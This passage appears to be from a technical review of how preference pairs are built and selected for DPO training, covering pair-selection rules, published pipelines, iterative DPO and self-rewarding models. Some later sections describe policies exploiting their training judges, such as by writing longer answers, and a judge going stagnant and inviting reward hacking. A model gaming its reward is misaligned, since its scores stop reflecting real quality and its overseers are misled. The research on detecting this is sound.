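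| Responses sampled | Expected position of the worst |
|---|---|
| 5 | $\mu-1.2\sigma$ |
| 25 | $\mu-2.0\sigma$ |
| 100 | $\mu-2.5\sigma$ |
| 200 | $\mu-2.7\sigma$ |

The worst of about 25 would be a better match. Real rewards may have a longer lower tail, which would narrow the difference. Experiments support the practical rule directly, so its success doesn't depend on this approximation. A developer could still test a group of 25.

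They also tried the responses closest to $\mu\pm3\sigma$ and $\mu\pm4\sigma$ and found no real difference from using the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. This is weak evidence because the most extreme of 200 responses usually lies within $3\sigma$ of the mean. The response closest to $\mu+4\sigma$ is therefore usually the highest-scoring one, so the runs trained on mostly the same pairs.

Extra sampling brought a modest gain. With 400 samples per prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 49.1 on AlpacaEval 2 under the new rule and 42.0 under the usual one. An earlier team had reported 48.2 for the usual rule with only five samples, and 53.7 for SimPO. The new rule therefore mainly prevents the harm that extra samples do under the usual rule.

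### Choosing pairs by difficulty

A developer can also choose pairs from a finished dataset without using a judge's scores. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) measures how strongly a model trained with DPO already separates the two responses in each pair.

One selection method measures a pair's difficulty by its implicit reward gap, the difference between the two responses' rewards in the DPO loss. A small gap means the model barely distinguishes the responses, so the pair counts as difficult. The method keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps.

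Developers can't measure the gaps with the model they are about to train, because every gap is zero before training. The main experiments therefore used a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO, together with its SFT version, to select data for Tülu 3's SFT version. Measuring each pair takes four passes, because both responses go through both models.

They justify this by arguing that pairs with small gaps have larger weights in the DPO loss. But those weights are for the model used to select the pairs. The new model starts with the same weight on every pair, so the argument doesn't show that the new model will learn more from the selected pairs.

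The ranking also puts negative gaps first. A gap is negative when the selecting model ranks the rejected response above the chosen one, either because the pair is hard or because the label is wrong. If this happens for 15% of the pairs, the selected 10% will all have negative gaps. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable, but their method doesn't exclude them.

In practice the method worked fairly well. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

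| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Most difficult 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.84 | 16.58 | 17.92 |
| Skywork | 18.13 | 19.60 | 20.56 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.44 | 17.53 | 18.41 |
| RLHFlow | 18.74 | 18.57 | 19.85 |

Training on the most difficult tenth of the pairs matched or beat training on the full dataset each time. A random tenth also came within 1.3 points of the full dataset and beat it on Skywork. Choosing by difficulty scored only 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than choosing at random. This advantage appeared on all four datasets, so it is probably real, but most of the saving comes from using less data.

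The results were more mixed for reward models. On RewardBench, training on the most difficult tenth of the Skywork data raised accuracy on the hard chat questions from 68.9% to 77.9%, but lowered accuracy on reasoning from 83.5% to 61.4%. Training on a random tenth also lowered reasoning accuracy, to 63.4%, so the drop probably comes more from the smaller dataset than from the choice of pairs.

### Do the findings conflict?

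The scores can't be compared across papers. Pan and colleagues report a starting score of 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2 for Tülu 3's SFT version, but Qi and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as the judge, report 2.57. The margins are also on different scales. AIR's marks are whole numbers from 0 to 9, while the Skywork rewards ran from about −24 to 21.

Studies disagree about whether a prompted language model or a reward model is the better judge. AIR got better results from a prompted Llama than from a Skywork reward model. Pan and colleagues used the same reward model and starting model. On 10,000 prompts where the reward model disagreed with a language model judge, they got better results by training on the reward model's choices.

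**Wide margins.** Margins of 4 or more clearly hurt results in AIR, but the widest gap gave the best result in Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback tiers. The prompts may explain the difference. Pan and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and changed only which responses they paired. In AIR, a pair can have a margin of 4 or more only if at least one response scored badly, so the wide-margin group probably contained different prompts from the other groups. AIR's results also show that prompts with widely varying marks make worse training data. One weak model, Phi-3-mini, may also have supplied many of the rejected responses, which would let the policy learn that model's style as a shortcut.

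If this is right, the 6-point margin of A over D is a warning sign about the prompt or the source of D, and isn't itself what makes the pair bad. AIR could test this by comparing A over B with A over D on the same prompts, but its published results don't include that comparison.

**The value of the rejected response.** With the same chosen response, moving the rejected one from $\mu+\sigma$ to $\mu-2\sigma$ added 13.5 points for Llama 3 8B Instruct. In the UltraFeedback experiments, widening the reward gap between the two responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Both results make sense if lowering the quality of the rejected response helps a lot until it is clearly worse than the chosen one, and little after that. Two good responses from the same policy may differ by less than the reward model's error, so many of the labels would be wrong. The narrowest gaps in the UltraFeedback experiments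 averaged 1.3 to 1.9 reward points, between responses from a mixture of sources, and may already have been wide enough to make the rejected response clearly worse.

Qi and colleagues recommend pairs with a small implicit gap, meaning that a trained model barely separates the two responses. AIR found pairs less useful when the judge's scores were close, as did Xiao and colleagues. The methods conflict only when both gaps are small. A pair with a clear margin from the judge and a small implicit gap would be both reliable and difficult. None of these studies selected such pairs, which seems the obvious combination to try.

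The delta learning experiments improved Llama 3.1 8B with chosen responses no better than its own, which contradicts the claim that DPO can't take a model beyond the quality of its chosen responses. The result is consistent with the measurements, which show that better chosen responses lead to better models but not where improvement stops. Even the low-tier chosen responses raised Tülu 3's score from 12.7 to 25.8, though the paper doesn't report how they compared with Tülu 3's own answers.

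The trend can also fail when both responses come from models much stronger than the student, as happened in the delta learning experiments.

### Which rule to use

For the bread question, the evidence clearly favours A as the chosen response. It doesn't settle whether the rejected response should be D or one of B and C, which depends on how the developer got the responses.

| Situation | Pairs to keep | Main evidence |
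|---|---|---|
| The policy wrote about five responses per prompt | Best over worst | Xiao and colleagues |
| The policy wrote dozens or hundreds per prompt | Best of all over the worst of a random five | Xiao and colleagues |
| Many models wrote the responses, and prompts are plentiful | Chosen mark of 8 or 9, margin of 2 or 3 | He and colleagues |
| Many models wrote the responses, and prompts are scarce | Best response over any that is clearly worse | Pan and colleagues |
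| The policy writes new rejected responses during training | Only prompts whose chosen response beats the policy's own; try imitation first | Pan and colleagues |
| No available response beats the policy's own | Pairs with a clear difference in quality, without imitation | Geng and colleagues |
| The dataset is large and already labelled, and compute is short | A random 10%, then the most difficult 10% if it does better | Qi and colleagues |

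Each rule assumes that the judge is reliable on these responses and that a response's label can't be inferred from its source. For difficulty-based selection, the developer should also check a sample of pairs with negative gaps by hand, because any wrong labels are probably concentrated there.

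## Complete pipelines, in one pass and in repeated rounds

Most of the experiments so far changed one part of a pipeline and kept the rest fixed. A developer who trains a model for release has to choose all the parts together. Six public recipes show how developers have done this.

| Recipe | Prompts | Responses | Judge | Format | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (2023) | Existing instruction datasets | Four per prompt, from a pool of models | GPT-4, on four criteria | Scores, from which users build pairs | 64,000 prompts |
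| Tülu 3 8B (2024) | Many from its own SFT data | Four per prompt, from a pool that includes its own SFT model | GPT-4o, on four criteria | Pairs | About 270,000 pairs |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Annotators' own | Two per prompt, from recent versions of the model | People | Pairs with four levels of strength | Not published |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | Mostly SFT prompts | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | None; the larger model wins | Pairs | 200,000 pairs |
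| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | Mostly SFT prompts, some with several turns | The same two models, and a pool | None for the first source, GPT-4.1 for the pool | Pairs | About 260,000 pairs |
| LLM-jp-4 8B (2026) | Mostly SFT prompts | Four per prompt, all from the model itself | gpt-oss-120b | Pairs | 154,561 pairs |

(Lambert's summary of Tülu 3 gives a million pairs, but the final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model was much smaller.)

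*Olmo 3* explains that its reasoning model doesn't use a judge because the older design needs a varied pool of generators, and few open models wrote out long reasoning at the time. Generating long reasoning also takes a lot of computation, so the team compared prompt mixes using short answers, then tried only the three best mixes with full reasoning. This assumes that the best prompts for short answers will also be good for long reasoning.

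With the Qwen3 pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still rising when the other two began to fall. The team therefore treats dataset size as a setting to tune.

### LLM-jp-4 step by step

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two models for Japanese and English that reason before they answer. The Japanese group LLM-jp trained both from scratch, using only SFT and DPO after the earlier stages. Each rule in its recipe for preference data addresses a problem found in other experiments.

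1. **Prompts.** The team drew most prompts at random from the SFT data and added one new source, a set of safety instructions. This avoids the cost of collecting prompts, though the model may give four similar answers to a question it has already practised.
2. **Responses.** Each SFT model wrote four responses to every prompt at temperature 1, so the two models have separate datasets. The responses are on-policy, and because one model wrote both sides of every pair, its style can't reveal which side won.
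3. **Marks.** The judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave helpfulness marks from 1 to 10, or safety marks from 1 to 5 for the safety prompts. Its instructions told it to concentrate on the final answer and not to penalise longer or shorter reasoning.
4. **Pairs.** The highest mark became the chosen response and the lowest became the rejected one. If several responses tied for lowest, the team could use two of them.
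5. **Thresholds.** For helpfulness, the chosen response needed at least 7 and a lead of at least 2 marks. For safety, it needed at least 4 and a lead of 1. These rules remove close pairs, where errors in judging matter most, and pairs in which even the better response is poor.
6. **Length.** The team dropped a pair if one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other, because judges tend to favour longer answers.

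Suppose the bread answers keep their marks of 9, 7, 7 and 3, and that A has 60 tokens and D has 80. The recipe keeps the pair in which A is preferred to D, with a margin of 6 and a length ratio of 1.33. If D had 100 tokens, the ratio would be 1.67 and the recipe would discard the pair.

Olmo 3 Instruct instead limits the length difference between the two responses in its chat data to 100 tokens. That would keep the second version of A and D but drop a pair with 1,000 and 1,200 tokens, which LLM-jp's ratio allows. A ratio is therefore stricter than a fixed limit for short answers and looser for long ones. Neither rule removes the bias completely. Under LLM-jp's rule, the chosen response could still be 40% longer in every pair.

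LLM-jp's selection rules are similar to those that did well in controlled tests. Xiao and colleagues found that pairing the best response with the worst is reasonable for four or five samples. But AIR also excluded margins of 4 or more, which LLM-jp keeps. These wide margins may be less risky for LLM-jp because no weak outside model supplied the rejected responses. The team also chose a cautious $\beta$ of 0.5. With a reward difference of 1, the exact solution to the standard objective then changes the odds between two responses by a factor of 7.4, compared with about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

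One weakness is that the judge, gpt-oss-120b, had also written most of the student's SFT reasoning and answers, and had filtered them using its own scores. The student wrote all four responses, so the judge couldn't favour one author over another, but it may have favoured the responses most like its own. The team used GPT-5.4, a different model from the same developer, to judge the final conversation tests.

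The main evaluation compares the finished models with other models, and their results are near those of gpt-oss-20b on several tests. This shows that the whole recipe works. The evaluation doesn't compare the models with their own SFT versions, so it doesn't measure how much the preference data added.

### What closed developers leave out

Companies that keep their models closed publish far less about preference data. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update names some of the reward signals but not their weights. Anthropic says that Claude ranks responses to make training data, but its constitution does not give the number of responses per prompt, the rules for selecting them or the size of the dataset. Outsiders can't reproduce these pipelines or test their parts separately. Nearly all the controlled evidence therefore comes from open models, most of them with 8 billion parameters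 or fewer, and some of the findings may not hold for the largest systems.

Model providers' terms can also restrict what open developers may use. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic limit the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, and that Meta's Llama licences set their own conditions. LLM-jp did not use OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Claude or Llama to build its data, and it excluded any dataset that it found had relied on them. It could still use gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released under an open-source licence. LLM-jp's rule would exclude UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 scored its responses, and the GPT-judged part of Olmo 3's data.

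### Starting again from the new model

A developer can repeat the whole pipeline, with the newly trained model writing the next candidates. If each round uses DPO, researchers call this iterative DPO.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, people compared new responses and could edit the better one. Meta retrained its reward model on all the comparisons so far and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled responses for SFT. It then ran DPO mainly on the latest comparisons, whose responses were closest to what the current model would write. The benchmark results are for the finished models, so they don't show what each round contributed.

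Repeated rounds can take a model much further from its starting point than a single round. In iterative DPO, the model from the last round usually becomes the next reference model. If the reward stays the same and every round reaches its exact solution, the policy after $T$ rounds is

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,T\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If each round uses the previous round's model as the reference and the reward stays the same, the exact solution after $T$ rounds is the same as after one round with $\beta$ divided by $T$. If two responses start out equally likely and differ in reward by 1, then with $\beta=1$ the odds favour the higher-reward response by 2.7 to 1 after one round and 20 to 1 after three. The penalty in each round limits only the distance from the previous model, so the total distance from the original model can keep growing. If the reference is always the original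 model, the exact solution is the same in every round.

*TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that this makes noisy preferences more dangerous, because a reference model distorted by bad labels passes the distortion on to the next objective. The danger is greater when the judge is biased than when it is merely inconsistent, because random errors partly cancel over several rounds while a constant bias keeps adding up. Suppose the better answer truly leads by 1, and the judge's random error, different each time, has a standard deviation of 2. Over four rounds, the true lead adds up to 4 and the random errors typically add up to about 4, so the lead grows from half the size of the typical error to the same size. Now suppose the judge instead always scores the worse answer 1.5 too high. The worse answer then leads by 0.5 in each round and by 2 after four, and the model ends up preferring it by 7.4 to 1.

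*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested the choice of starting model by introducing small traits through seed data. In one set of experiments, Qwen3-4B-Instruct began with 100 seed examples. When each cycle of DPO started from the previous model, two of the traits, labelled "lucky" and "bliss", mostly grew stronger, and in some runs became extreme. When each cycle started from the original model, the traits mostly did not grow. This matches what the exact solution predicts, although real training stops well before reaching that solution.

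### A model that marks its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed the separate judge. They trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 example judgements. An earlier version of the model had written these judgements, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers as people had.

In each later round, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The model under training wrote four answers to each prompt, marked each answer out of 5 three times, and averaged the marks. The answers with the highest and lowest averages formed a pair unless they tied.

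| Model | New training data | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Human answers and examples of judging | 9.94% |
| Second | 3,964 pairs that the first model wrote and marked | 15.38% |
| Third | 6,942 pairs that the second model wrote and marked | 20.44% |

In direct comparisons with GPT-4 as judge, the second model beat the first 55.5% of the time and lost 11.7%, with the rest tied. The third beat the second 47.7% of the time and lost 12.5%, but it also trained on more pairs, so the gain can't be credited only to a better judge. The method did not improve results in mathematics and logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues think this is because it mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

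*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the same loop to reasoning. The model learns to judge individual steps, searches for better and worse ones, and trains on the resulting pairs with a step-level version of DPO. The updated model then writes and judges the steps for the next round.

### When candidates grow alike

Self-judgement narrows a model's output most clearly when the judgement is simply the model's own confidence. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies this case in theory, with each response's log-probability under the current policy as its reward. Putting that reward into the standard objective, with the current policy as the reference, gives

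$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first answer rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, whether it is right or wrong. A model that marks answers against written criteria, as in Yuan et al., can at least give its most likely answer a low mark.

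Experiments have found less narrowing than this calculation suggests. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports up to six rounds of DPO on a model that describes another model's internal activations in words. The descriptions improved most in the first few rounds. Different inputs still produced different descriptions, but each description became more repetitive. The researchers therefore chose the final version by its validation results rather than automatically using the last round. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, the responses that showed a trait became less predictable rather than more alike as the trait grew.

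How researchers measure variety can change their conclusions, as Olmo 3's reasoning model shows. After one round of DPO, its next-token choices were more predictable than the SFT model's, but it was more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once when each model had up to 32 attempts. That round used other models' responses, so the result could be different after several rounds of self-training.

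Later rounds usually use fresh responses from the current model to keep the preference pairs useful, but the measured benefit varies. In Zephyr's second round, fresh responses helped far more than further off-policy data did. Pan and colleagues, however, found no consistent gain from refreshing only the rejected responses.

### When the judge falls behind

A judge's accuracy on old responses may not carry over to new ones. Yuan and colleagues report that their model became a better judge with each round, but they tested this against human rankings of human-written answers. The test didn't measure how well the third model judged its own answers, which it would have to judge in a fourth round.

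One remedy is to train the judge as well. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the same model writes responses, judges them and then judges its own judgements. The better and worse judgements form extra pairs for DPO. The researchers compared this with the self-rewarding method, adding length control to both. Each round used 5,000 prompts, with seven responses per prompt. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

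| Round | Self-rewarding | Judge trained as well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 4.0 |

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes the problem this addresses as a stagnant judge, whose feedback stops improving and leads to reward hacking. The self-rewarding model gained only 0.6 points in the last round, which is consistent with feedback that has stopped improving. But its win rate never fell, so these figures are not evidence of reward hacking. Most of the advantage from training the judge appeared in the fourth round, although the researchers had trained it in the first two rounds and used only response pairs in the third.

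For Llama 3, Meta collected new human comparisons of recent responses and retrained the reward model on the old and new comparisons together. The old data should help the reward model keep penalizing faults that the current model no longer shows but could show again. But Meta did not publish a test against a reward model trained only on recent data, so the effect of keeping the old data is unknown.

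### When the policy exploits the judge

The clearest sign that a policy is exploiting its training judge is that its scores from that judge rise while its scores from an independent judge fall. Liu, Yu and colleagues found this pattern with judges that gave scores without reasoning. They trained their policies with continuous reinforcement learning, which gives a policy many more chances to learn a judge's weaknesses than a few rounds of DPO.

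Program-checked rewards can cause a similar problem. When the Olmo 3 team ran reinforcement learning only on tasks with checkable instructions, higher scores on IFEval, which tests exact instruction following, came with lower scores on AlpacaEval, which measures general answer quality. Training on a mixture of tasks, some graded by a language model, kept the IFEval gains without lowering AlpacaEval scores. The mixed run earned lower rewards during training than separate runs on each kind of task, but performed as well or better on the benchmarks. The team suggests that mixing may have prevented some reward hacking.

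Evidence from repeated DPO is harder to interpret. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) scores new responses by the log-ratios of a model already trained with DPO. The method's length-corrected win rate fell in the third round, as did that of a baseline using a prompted judge. For the baseline trained from Llama 3 8B, the two versions of the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell by 2.6 and 4.9 points between the second and third rounds. Exploitation could explain these declines. The researchers instead suspect that the cause was reusing the same prompts in every round, but they did not test new prompts.

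A model can easily exploit many judges by writing longer answers. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) introduces a length penalty in the second round for one Mistral model and in the third for another. This suggests that length becomes a problem only after some self-training, and that developers should check it after every round.

### Testing the couplings

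Olmo 3 is the best test of Song's claim that synthesis limits evaluation. The team tried to improve an older recipe by using better generators and replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The scores are for an early 7-billion-parameter model, and the average covers nine benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard (BBH).

| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 47.7 |
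| Older OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 35.2 | 55.6 |
| Better generators and judge | 55.4 | 47.5 | 51.2 |
| Also: weak models always among the generators | 56.3 | 44.4 | 50.4 |
| Also: always reject the worst response | 57.4 | 47.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 | 46.1 | 49.5 |
| Both kinds of pair together | 60.4 | 49.8 | 66.9 |

Better generators and a better judge raised AlpacaEval 2 by 12.3 points but did not improve the average. The team attributes this to too little contrast within the pairs, because nearly all the new responses were good. Putting weaker responses back raised the average by 0.9 points, and always using the worst response as the rejected one added another 1.1. This is direct evidence that a judge's usefulness depends on the responses it judges. However, the effect is modest, and adding weak models lowered AlpacaEval 2 by 3.1 points.

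LLM-jp-4's data points the same way. On its own Japanese mathematics problems, the stronger model produced fewer pairs that passed all the rules.

| Reasoning effort | Pairs from the 8B model | Pairs from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,251 | 1,328 |
| Medium | 1,200 | 750 |
| High | 478 | 324 |

A likely reason is that four correct solutions often get similar marks. Long reasoning could also have exceeded the 64,000-token limit more often at high effort, but that doesn't easily explain why the larger model produced fewer pairs at every effort level. The report doesn't give the number of problems each model attempted, so these counts are weaker evidence than a controlled test.

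A judge may also be more useful when more models write the responses. When Geng and colleagues used only two Qwen models, labels from GPT-4o worked no better than labels based on model size. Curci and colleagues found that judged data from many models beat unjudged data from roughly the same pool by 0.5 to 2.1 points. One possible reason is that, in a large pool, any of the models can write the better answer to a particular prompt. But the two teams also trained different models on different prompts, so the number of models may not explain the difference in their results.

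These recipes provide little support for Song's claim that evaluation limits instantiation. All six end in pairs, and five judge or rank only whole responses or final turns, so there is nothing to compare. The step-by-step version of self-rewarding changes both the judgements and the training format, so we can't tell which change matters.

The claim that instantiation affects later synthesis has better support. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, restarting from the original model mostly prevented the growth that occurred when each cycle built on the last. What the model learned in one round therefore affected what it wrote in the next, but this doesn't confirm Song's more specific concern that later candidates become too alike to compare.

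Olmo 3 also shows that choices about preference data can affect later training. Limiting the length of responses lowered the model's scores after DPO, especially in mathematics. But after reinforcement learning, the models trained on length-limited pairs did better than those that had started with higher scores. The team conjectures that shorter answers make better use of the 8,000 tokens available to the 7B model during reinforcement learning. Choosing the version with the highest score after DPO would therefore have led to a weaker final model.
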